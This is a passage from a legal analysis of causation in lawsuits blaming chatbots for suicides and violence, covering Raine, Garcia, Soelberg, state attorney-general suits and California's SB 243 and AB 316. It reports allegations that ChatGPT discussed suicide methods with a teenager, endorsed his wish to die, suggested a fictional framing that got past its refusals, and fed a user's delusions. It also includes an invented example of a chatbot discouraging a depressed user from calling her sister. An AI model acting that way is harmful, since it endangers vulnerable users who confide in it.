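The number of referrals is also uncertain. A Washington Post analysis of Adam's account found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The counts may differ because advice to talk to a trusted person could count as a referral but not as a warning. The family does not deny that ChatGPT gave such advice. Adam's father saw help-line messages "again and again" in the log, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database. Their position in the log is what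 matters, because a referral that ended a dangerous conversation is very different from one that ChatGPT followed with an hour of harmful replies.

The parties also agree that Adam reported earlier suicidal thoughts, since his parents' complaint quotes his message saying he had been suicidal since about age 11. If that is accurate, he had lived with these thoughts for about five years. OpenAI can argue that a long illness became fatal, while his parents can argue that he had survived it until something changed.

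The complaint attributes part of the change to OpenAI, which on February 12, 2025 loosened ChatGPT's rules on suicide. Adam's use and his messages about self-harm then rose sharply. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the looser rules cannot explain how those discussions began. His worsening illness could explain the later rise just as well.

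The chat log shows that in April Adam was still discussing a date in August for his death, and ChatGPT mentioned that date in their last conversation. If its replies that night led him to act almost four months sooner, they were a but-for cause of his death, even if he would otherwise have died in August. This argument depends on how firm the August plan was, which a few messages cannot establish.

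### Software that classifies messages

Long-term users can exchange tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot, so experts will often rely on software to sort them. *Raine* shows why a judge should look closely at the results. Of the 377 messages flagged for self-harm, fewer than half (181) scored above 50 percent, and only 23 scored above 90 percent. A score is not automatically a probability, so an expert would have to compare a sample with human judgments to show what each level means.

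According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that its moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. But because dangerous messages are rare, a program can classify nearly all messages correctly and still raise more false alarms than true ones.

The last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0 percent. His parents can cite this miss as evidence of a defective safeguard, but it also casts doubt on the tool that produced their other figures.

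Lawyers also need to establish when the software produced the scores. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time. Scores from that period would help prove what the company could have known and when it could have acted, but scores an expert generated later would show only how the software rates the messages now.

In a sound analysis, the expert would define the categories before anyone saw the results and apply them to the whole log, including safe replies. Human raters who did not know which side had hired them would check a random sample. Even then, the expert could say only how often ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, and would need other evidence to show how that encouragement affected the user.

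### Getting the logs and quoting them fairly

Adam's parents found the conversations by searching his devices after he died. They spent 10 days reading thousands of messages, according to The Independent. Other families may not have a password, or the user may have deleted conversations. Those families have to ask the company for whatever it has kept.

Courts can order companies to hand over logs. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco told OpenAI to provide copies of a man's chats in a suit by his former girlfriend, who says that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). In a copyright case, a federal court required OpenAI to preserve users' logs and later to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed, according to the Los Angeles Daily Journal. Injury plaintiffs could use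 a similar sample to learn whether a chatbot flattered one user more than it flattered others, but the sample would not show which users later died.

Each side can choose chat passages that favor it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint included "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. The company filed the transcripts under seal and reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

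The amended complaint shows how much the choice of passage can matter. Two of its quotations from ChatGPT's last reply end with words that seem to accept Adam's wish to die. Another includes a later line from the same reply, "But before you lean into anything final . . . Let's just talk." A jury should see that line, even though it does not make the reply safe. The complaint also gives two dates for one exchange, five days before Adam's death in one paragraph and the day before his death in another. That difference could matter to an expert deciding whether a reply influenced him.

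Under California's evidence code, when one party introduces part of a conversation, the other may introduce the rest on the same subject. Experts should still read the complete log, because excerpts chosen by lawyers can bias their opinions before trial.

### What the logs leave out

A chat log covers only what a person told one chatbot about his life. The Daily Wire, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Adam had been ill, was doing his schoolwork at home and had been removed from his basketball team. Medical and school records could show when these things happened, and friends could describe how he reacted. His phone might also show searches or conversations with other chatbots.

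A chat log describes offline events only as the user reported them. OpenAI's lawyers cite Adam's statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. In one message quoted in the complaint, he says he tried to get his mother to notice an injury and she said nothing. She may not have seen it, or may have understood the moment differently.

Motives are also hard to infer. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Adam disguised his intentions to get around warnings (The Decoder). The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he was "building a character" after it had resisted a question. But the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had already offered to help if his questions were for a piece of writing. The log can show who first mentioned fiction, but not whether Adam would have thought of the idea himself.

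A chat log also does not show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Sophie, another young person who died, had confided in ChatGPT. Her mother told WKBW, a television station, that the family cannot know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not had ChatGPT.

### The same person with a safer chatbot

Adam's father told reporters, "He would be here but for ChatGPT." He was comparing what happened with what would have happened if Adam had never used ChatGPT. In a design defect claim, the jury has to compare what happened with what would have happened if Adam had used a safer version. The table shows how the two comparisons can differ for a user who died after using a defective chatbot.

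| Outcome without any chatbot | Outcome with a safer chatbot | Was the defect a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | Yes |
| Lives | Dies | No, because the safer design would not have prevented the death |
| Dies | Lives | Yes, though the company may say it had no duty to rescue the user |
| Dies | Dies | No |

The plaintiff has to specify the safer design, and one candidate in *Raine* is OpenAI's own earlier policy. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, but in May 2024 the company instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation," according to TIME. OpenAI still blocked requests for copyrighted text, according to the complaint. These facts suggest that a stricter rule was feasible, but they don't show that it would have saved Adam. A refusal would have denied him ChatGPT's encouragement and practical information. He might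 then have talked to his family, or he might have turned to another source or felt rejected.

An expert also could not assume that a written rule would have made GPT-4o refuse every time over months of conversation. The complaint cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time after a single prompt, but only 73.5 percent of the time in longer exchanges.

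Replaying Adam's messages to a safer model could show only the first reply that would have been different. After that reply, Adam might have written something else, so the rest of his log would no longer show how the conversation would have gone.

An alert to his parents would be easier to evaluate. They could testify about what they would have done, and a jury could compare that with how they responded to earlier problems. They would still have to show that the software would have sent the alert in time.

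### Whether anyone would have heeded a warning

In a failure-to-warn claim, causation depends on what people would have done if they had known more, assuming ChatGPT behaved the same way. Adam's parents say adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor his use and made him more skeptical of the chatbot.

The claim about the parents is stronger. They believed he was using a homework tool, and they could have restricted it without his cooperation. Any parent in their position would say after a child's death that they would have restricted it. Lawyers will therefore look for evidence from before the death, such as limits the parents had set on other apps or their response to a school's warning about social media.

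How Adam would have responded to a warning is harder to predict. OpenAI can point out that he kept talking to ChatGPT after dozens of referrals to help, which suggests that he would have ignored a warning too. But most of those referrals came when he was already attached to the chatbot and in crisis. A warning in September 2024 would have reached him earlier, when he was asking about geometry.

In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow claimed that Pfizer should have warned her husband's doctor about a risk of suicide with Zoloft. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because she had no evidence that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe it. Some states presume that people heed adequate warnings, but the trial judge declined to apply that presumption under California law.

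### An invented case with three possible causes

Nora is a hypothetical 23-year-old who has had depression since she was 17. At 20 she became suicidal, told her sister and recovered with treatment. On January 5 she begins talking to a chatbot for several hours every night. On March 1 her doctor changes her antidepressant, and a week later she writes that she is restless and cannot sleep. On March 20 she writes that she wants to call her sister. The chatbot replies that her sister would only panic and that it understands Nora better than her sister does. She does not call, and dies by suicide on April 5.

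An expert could rule in depression, and could rule in the medication because the FDA found more suicidal behavior among adults under 25 who took antidepressants. If the judge has accepted evidence that discouraging a depressed person from seeking help can contribute to suicide, the expert could also rule in the chatbot's reply.

The records help with timing. Pharmacy records and a blood test could show whether Nora was taking the new drug. If she wrote hopeless messages throughout February, the change in medication did not start her decline, but may have worsened it.

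To test for but-for cause, the jury keeps Nora's depression and the medication change in place and imagines a safer reply, such as one that encouraged the call. Her history is the family's best evidence, because at 20 she told her sister and survived. But the family must show both that Nora would have called and that the call would have saved her. If each is 70 percent likely, the chance of both is only 49 percent, so the family would narrowly lose.

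If the jury finds that she would probably have lived, it then applies California's substantial factor test. Jurors could decide that depression mattered most and still find for the family, because the defect's contribution only has to be more than trivial.

Changing the facts changes the answer.

| Facts | But-for cause? | Substantial factor? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply prevented a call that would have saved Nora | Yes | Yes |
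| Nora had already decided not to call, and a safer reply would not have changed her mind | No | No |
| Nora would have called, but the call would not have saved her | No | No |
| The drug reaction and the replies were each enough to cause her death that night | No | Possibly |

The last row reflects an exception for independent causes, each of which would have been enough alone. The classic example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, but the people who set them can still be held liable. Nora's family would have trouble using the exception because it would need an expert to show that the chatbot's replies would have led to her death that night even without the drug reaction, and a chat log and a medical file could hardly prove that.

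## Whether the user's own act breaks the causal chain

Even if a jury accepts that a chatbot can push a depressed person toward suicide (general causation) and that its replies did so in one man's case (specific causation), his family can still lose on proximate cause. The law may treat his suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the defendant of liability. The same problem arises when a user attacks someone else.

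### The traditional rule on suicide and its exceptions

American courts traditionally regarded suicide as a deliberate choice, so they did not hold people legally responsible for suicides their negligence had led to. A careless driver who hit a pedestrian would owe damages for the man's broken leg and later depression, but not for his suicide. Courts made exceptions when the defendant's wrong had taken away the person's self-control or the defendant had a special duty to keep the person safe. Some now also allow a claim if the suicide was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct.

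*Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 decision by a California appeals court, describes the exception for lost self-control. If negligence makes a person mentally ill and the illness produces an uncontrollable impulse to kill himself, the negligent party can be liable for his death. If he understands what he is doing and could stop himself, the suicide is an independent act. The rule is easier on plaintiffs when the defendant intended to cause serious distress. That defendant can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person kept his self-control. Most chatbot plaintiffs allege negligence and defective design, so they can't easily use that rule.

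The impulse exception fits some chatbot deaths better than others. A psychotic man who believes that dying will unite him with a chatbot may not understand what he is doing. Someone who plans his death for months appears to have more control, although a psychiatrist might testify that he could not stop planning. Persuasion is awkward for plaintiffs because a chat log in which the chatbot talks a user into suicide is good evidence of but-for causation, but also suggests that he weighed reasons and made a choice. Plaintiffs who rely on the exception also need more from their experts on general causation, because evidence that chatbots deepen depression does not show that they can destroy self-control.

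Hospitals are the usual example of a special duty. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that staff who have reason to think a patient will harm himself must take reasonable care to prevent it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court refused to impose such a duty on pastors who had counseled a suicidal 24-year-old. They knew he was in danger, but they had no custody of him, and the court held that knowledge alone was not enough to create a duty.

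Like the pastors in *Nally*, a chatbot company has no custody of its users. But *Nally* mainly concerned the pastors' failure to refer the man to a psychiatrist. A family that accuses ChatGPT of making a user worse can argue that it need not show a special duty, because California ordinarily requires people to take care with dangers they create.

In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), Florida's Supreme Court treated the foreseeability of a patient's suicide as a matter of proximate cause, which juries usually decide. Her doctor had changed her antidepressant without seeing her, and she killed herself the next day. The court held that he owed her ordinary medical care even though he had no duty to prevent an outpatient's suicide.

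A California appeals court took a narrower view of foreseeability in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit over a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that the First Amendment protected the music and that the death was not a foreseeable result of selling it. The court noted that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not interacted with particular listeners. A chatbot company can't easily rely on that reasoning, because its product responds to each user individually, sometimes after the user has disclosed a suicide plan.

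### What the Garcia ruling decided

No court appears to have ruled in a chatbot case on whether a user's suicide is a superseding cause. The fullest discussion of related questions is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a 2025 order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway accepted Megan Garcia's factual allegations as true, as judges do at the pleading stage. She did not have to accept legal conclusions, so she could have disregarded a bare statement that a design "proximately caused" a death.

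The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent Sewell Setzer's suicide. Under the Florida cases Conway cited, a defendant without such a duty is not liable for another person's suicide, but can assume the duty by taking custody of that person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this. According to one of the Florida cases, a hospital's duty depends on the patient's confinement and the staff's ability to supervise and restrain him.

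Conway found a duty on a different ground. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks before they released Character.AI, partly because Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Conway reasoned that if this was true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control.

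This finding on duty does not settle proximate cause, although both involve foreseeability. A judge deciding duty considers whether releasing the chatbot created a general danger, while a jury deciding proximate cause considers whether this boy's death was a foreseeable result of what the company did.

On factual causation, Conway wrote that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This but-for reasoning does not address his own decision to act. She also let a consumer protection claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. Garcia had not alleged that he believed the chatbots posing as therapists were licensed, so the order ties his harm to the humanlike design rather than the false credentials.

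The failure-to-warn claim raised proximate cause directly. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warning cannot claim that its wording caused the injury. The defendants said the complaint should have shown that Garcia restricted her son's technology or routinely read software warnings. Judge Conway knew of no case that required a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers.

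Other allegations give that claim some support. Sewell's therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media for his problems. His parents took away his phone five days before he died, so they were willing to act, but he found it again.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a blog post highly critical of the ruling, Eric Goldman predicted that the parties would argue about duty again at summary judgment, with evidence instead of allegations. He also questioned whether Garcia would have seen a warning in an app that her son used. The case settled before either side could test these points.

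No ruling on the merits of the complaints in JCCP 5431, the coordinated ChatGPT cases, appears to be public as of early December 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge was still planning the litigation in late July. Plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

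### Violence against other people

When a user attacks someone else, the victim has made no choice, but the attacker's crime comes between the chatbot and the injury. California's standard jury instructions treat superseding cause as a defense, so the chatbot company would have to prove that the attack was highly unusual and that the company had no reason to expect it.

Families have usually lost similar suits against media companies. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court held that a shooting was not a foreseeable result of distributing entertainment and regarded the boy's deliberate violence as a superseding cause. It also held that the ideas in games and films are not products. Conway cited the case in *Garcia*, but only for that last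 point.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the family of a driver killed during a radio contest. A Los Angeles station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city, and two teenagers racing to find him forced the other driver off the road. The court held the station liable despite the teenagers' reckless driving, because the risk of such driving was what made the contest careless. But the teenagers did not mean to hurt anyone, and courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause.

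The lawsuits over the Soelberg deaths fall between these two cases. The companies in *James* knew nothing about the boy who used their products. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the complaint by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, which alleges that ChatGPT "convinced Mr. Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him." If the chat log confirms this, his attack on her was much easier to foresee than a shooting by someone who plays violent games. The complaint also alleges factual cause, claiming that neither death would have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, but the estate will still have to prove foreseeability.

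In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the estate's case. He wrote that whether the chatbot encouraged violence in a way that caused Suzanne Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's suicide. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

Juries in the two cases could therefore reach different results. Soelberg died after killing his mother, so OpenAI could argue that the killing led to his suicide and that his conversations with ChatGPT were too remote a cause. His estate could answer that the same delusion caused both deaths.

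Foreseeability is easier to prove if the company had noticed the attacker before the attack. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families fault OpenAI for not alerting the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning." In the Florida State University case, by contrast, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

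Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California has required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. That duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and no court appears to have extended it to a chatbot company. Even if one did, the Tumbler Ridge families would have to show that a report would have led the police to stop the shooting.

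### Misuse by distressed users

In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and prohibit people from bypassing safeguards or using ChatGPT for self-harm.

Breaking the terms of use does not by itself defeat a product claim. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if the company proves that it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A rule against self-harm conversations may help the plaintiffs, since it suggests that OpenAI expected some users to have them.

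In their original complaint, the Raines call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices," Daily Journal reports. To show that the death was foreseeable, they can point to the hundreds of his messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm. The company's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is weaker evidence, because OpenAI published it six months after he died. Rinkerman lists the duty to identify likely misuse among the core issues courts have not resolved.

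The defense has a stronger argument when the user bypassed a safeguard. If a user invents a story to get information the chatbot has refused to give, jurors may hold him partly responsible for what follows. The argument is weaker if distressed teenagers commonly do this, or if the chatbot suggested the story first, as the Raines allege.

Misuse is a poor defense in most delusion cases. A man who talks to ChatGPT for hours about his fears, and reads in its replies that they are justified, has used it for conversation, which is what the company offers. He has not used deceptive prompts or evaded any safeguards.

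### Dividing fault between the user and the company

A user's conduct can reduce damages without ending the case. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the plaintiff's award falls by the plaintiff's own share. California has applied this to product claims since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so a jury there could find that a user's misuse was foreseeable and still reduce the award because of it. In a wrongful death suit, the dead person's share of the fault reduces what the family receives.

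States differ on whether a plaintiff can recover damages when jurors find the user mostly at fault. California reduces the award in proportion to the user's share of fault, however large it is. Florida has barred recovery since 2023 if that share is above 50 percent. The table assumes damages of $5 million and no other party at fault.

| User's share of fault | Company pays in California | Company pays in Florida |
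|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 60% | $2 million | Nothing |

Plaintiffs can argue that a suicidal person's share of the fault should be small or zero. If that person was a child, jurors compare the child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age, not that of an adult. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) that a hospital with a duty to protect a suicidal patient could not reduce the damages by blaming her for harming herself. A chatbot company would answer that it has no comparable duty.

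When a user attacks someone else, the victim is seldom at fault, but the attacker's share of the fault can reduce what the company owes. California makes each defendant responsible for all economic losses, such as lost income, but only for its percentage of other losses, such as the loss of companionship. Suppose jurors award $1 million for economic losses and $4 million for the rest, and assign 70 percent of the fault to an attacker who has no money and 30 percent to the company. The company would pay the full $1 million and 30 percent of the $4 million, for a total of $2.2 million.

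The same family might recover the whole $5 million in Florida. The state's Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a negligent business cannot reduce its share by blaming a deliberate attacker. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for property owners, but not for businesses in general.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors may also want to blame the chatbot itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes. Participants were 199 people in the United States, recruited through an online research service, who each received two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that injured a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

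Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Before a third round, the researchers told participants how their percentages would affect what each party paid.

Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one. Three participants began with the same percentages for the manuscript story but changed them differently.

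| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's entire share to the company. The second spread it roughly in proportion to the existing shares. The third gave more to the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

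Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean blame moving from the AI to the victim or the user. If the company should absorb all of the AI's blame, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent). If a proportional split is acceptable, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The 73 percent figure depends on a moral view about who should answer for an AI, so the 27 percent figure is better evidence that jurors are sometimes more lenient toward the company once they can no longer blame its product.

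In the third round, some participants learned about a rule with a cutoff, such as one that denies the victim any money at 50 percent fault or more. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent) crossed the relevant cutoff after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among participants who had not. After statistical adjustment, learning about a cutoff raised the share of answers on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent while giving essentially the same explanation as before. A family in Florida therefore could not count on sympathetic jurors to keep a user's share at or below 50 percent.

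Participants assigned the victim in the weight-loss story an average of 64 percent of the fault in the second round. The AI had recommended seeing a doctor, and one participant wrote that the victim bore most of the fault because he ignored the warning. A chatbot company that points to its crisis hotline referrals would hope for the same reaction. But the 64 percent figure does not predict a verdict in a case like *Raine*, because the researchers wrote the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

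None of the stories involved suicide or violence, and participants answered alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. In a suicide case, unlike in the stories, the user is also the victim, so any blame that jurors assigned to the person in either role would reduce the family's award. However, jurors might feel more sympathy for a suicidal teenager than for a man who ignored medical advice.

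Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who are careless with AI should be jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either one. This could help people injured by a careless user who has no money. It would do little for the family of a user who died by suicide, because the user's own share of the fault would still reduce the award.

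## Claims and statutes that lighten the burden of proving causation

A family that sues over a suicide usually has to prove general causation, specific causation and proximate cause, and can lose on any of them. Some claims and statutes require less proof of causation. The table compares the main ones with proportional liability, a proposal to pay plaintiffs in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm.

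| Route | General causation | Specific causation |
|---|---|---|
| State suit for penalties over deceptive statements | Not required, unless the state alleges a hidden danger | Not required |
| State suit over a public nuisance | Required, for harm to the public | Not required for each victim |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Required | Required |
| California's AB 316, on defenses | Required | Required, but the company cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
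| European Union's Product Liability Directive | Needed as evidence that the harm is typical or the link likely | Presumed unless the company rebuts it |
| Proportional liability | Required | Replaced by a probability that sets the payment |

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that act, a statement is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances," so the state does not have to produce anyone who believed the statement and was hurt.

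The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation. According to the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 501.207* (2025) shows that the state can also ask for an injunction against someone "likely to violate" the act. These rules resemble the lenient standard for regulation that Judge Weinstein contrasted with injury law in the Agent Orange litigation.

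For example, the complaint quotes OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida could try to prove that this is misleading with tests in which ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to accounts registered to teenagers. It would not matter if the accounts belonged to researchers who were never at risk. The allegation that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability has even less to do with illness. To support that allegation, the complaint cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45 percent of questions about the news.

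General causation matters again when a company is accused of deceiving people by not disclosing a risk. Florida alleges that OpenAI concealed the risks of addiction and cognitive decline in children. A company cannot mislead people by leaving out a danger that does not exist, so the state would need evidence that ChatGPT can cause these harms. It might need less evidence than an injured plaintiff would, since a reasonable parent would want to know about a serious risk before scientists had confirmed it.

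The counts on unfair practices also require more than a misleading statement. Under the test Florida relies on in its complaint, a practice is unfair only if it substantially injures consumers, they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm. Florida will need evidence of general causation if it relies on psychiatric injury, but not if it relies on a different injury, such as the alleged collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

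The act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 501.212*, so bereaved families still have to sue for negligence or a defective product. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion also prevents the state from using the act to collect damages for users' deaths. Private plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases use California's unfair competition law, which requires a loss of money or property. A subscription fee might satisfy that requirement, but the law lets private plaintiffs recover only restitution and an injunction, not damages for a death.

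### The suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share the same outside lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Texas also sued that month under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that no system is perfect and pointing to its protections for teenagers.

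The need to prove causation depends on which claims a state brings. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes Arizona's suit as relying entirely on consumer protection law. Its allegations include false statements about safety and concealment of how sycophancy and humanlike behavior foster dependency. Arkansas also claims negligence, public nuisance and defective design, which require proof of harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models.

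Montana's privacy law prohibits a company from using a design feature, without consent, to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of its service. Montana would have to show that a feature affected how much minors used ChatGPT, but not that it made anyone ill. OpenAI may have the best evidence, since companies often give a new feature to randomly chosen users and measure how much longer they stay.

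These suits can therefore succeed without establishing that ChatGPT causes suicide or psychosis. A settlement like the one Meta reached with the states in August 2026 would establish even less. The Kansas Attorney General's *news releases* (2026) value that settlement at $17.1 billion. But the state suits could still help private plaintiffs by uncovering internal safety tests and data on users in distress. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general had asked OpenAI for information by June.

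### Causation in nuisance, restitution and injunction claims

Florida's complaint defines a public nuisance as something that annoys the community or harms public health. To win on the health theory, the state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct harmed the health of Floridians as a group, but not which suicides ChatGPT caused. In Weinstein's example of the indeterminate plaintiff, a state could prove the 100 extra cancers even though no patient could prove that his cancer was one of them. But a state still needs the kind of population study that nobody has published on chatbots and suicide.

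A California appeals court applied this approach to lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). It held three companies liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes, without proof of whose paint was in any particular house. But it excluded homes built after 1950, because the evidence did not show that the companies' earlier promotions had led anyone to use lead paint in those homes. A court could similarly ask Florida to link the harm to OpenAI's own conduct rather than to chatbots in general. Some states reject such claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

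Restitution requires a link between the deception and a payment, so to get subscriptions refunded, Florida will have to connect the fees to OpenAI's misleading statements, perhaps with a survey of what subscribers believed. Someone who used the free version has no fee to recover. Florida also seeks damages for negligence and defective design, and in those counts it alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause of injury to the state's citizens.

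The broadest request is for an injunction. In September 2026 Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge could order OpenAI to correct an advertisement after finding it misleading, but would probably want strong evidence of danger before banning ChatGPT for all minors in the state.

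### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to companies that operate companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. These companies must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. OpenAI could dispute whether a general assistant like ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

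The law lets people sue if they have suffered "injury in fact as a result of a violation," according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Plaintiffs must therefore still prove both general and specific causation. If a company had no suicide protocol and a user died, his family would have to show that the missing protocol led to his death. This requires almost the same comparison with a safer chatbot as a design defect claim does.

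The law lightens only the burden of proving the amount of harm. A successful plaintiff receives actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*. The minimum makes little difference to a wrongful death claim, where actual damages are far higher. It could help a teenager with weeks of distress but no medical bills. If each of 60 conversations counted as a violation, she could recover $60,000, but a court might count the missing protocol as one violation and award $1,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because it could lead to large damage claims.

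SB 243 may also help with an ordinary negligence claim, because its remedies add to those under other laws. Under California's evidence code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a safety law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The plaintiff would not have to prove what a reasonable company would have done, but would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

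The law took effect too late to cover the conversations in *Raine* and the other early suits, because new duties normally apply only to later conduct. Legiplex's *Companion chatbots* lists more proposed California bills on companion chatbots, including AB 1988 on "crisis interruption pauses." Lawyers will therefore have to match each conversation to the version of the law in force on that date.

### The ban on blaming an autonomous AI

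Under AB 316, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell citing cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide."

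The ban rules out one argument about superseding cause. Without it, a company might have argued that its model produced a dangerous reply on its own, in a way nobody had programmed or could have predicted, and that the reply broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the death.

Defendants can still contest causation in other ways. The statute, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a defendant present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The bill introduced in January 2025, printed in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), lacked this clause. Amendments that September clarified which defenses and evidence remained available. OpenAI can therefore still argue that Adam Raine's illness preceded his use of ChatGPT and that he misused the product. It could also argue that it could not have foreseen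 a particular reply, as long as it did not present the AI's independence as a defense in itself, though judges may find it hard to tell those two arguments apart.

### Bills in Congress

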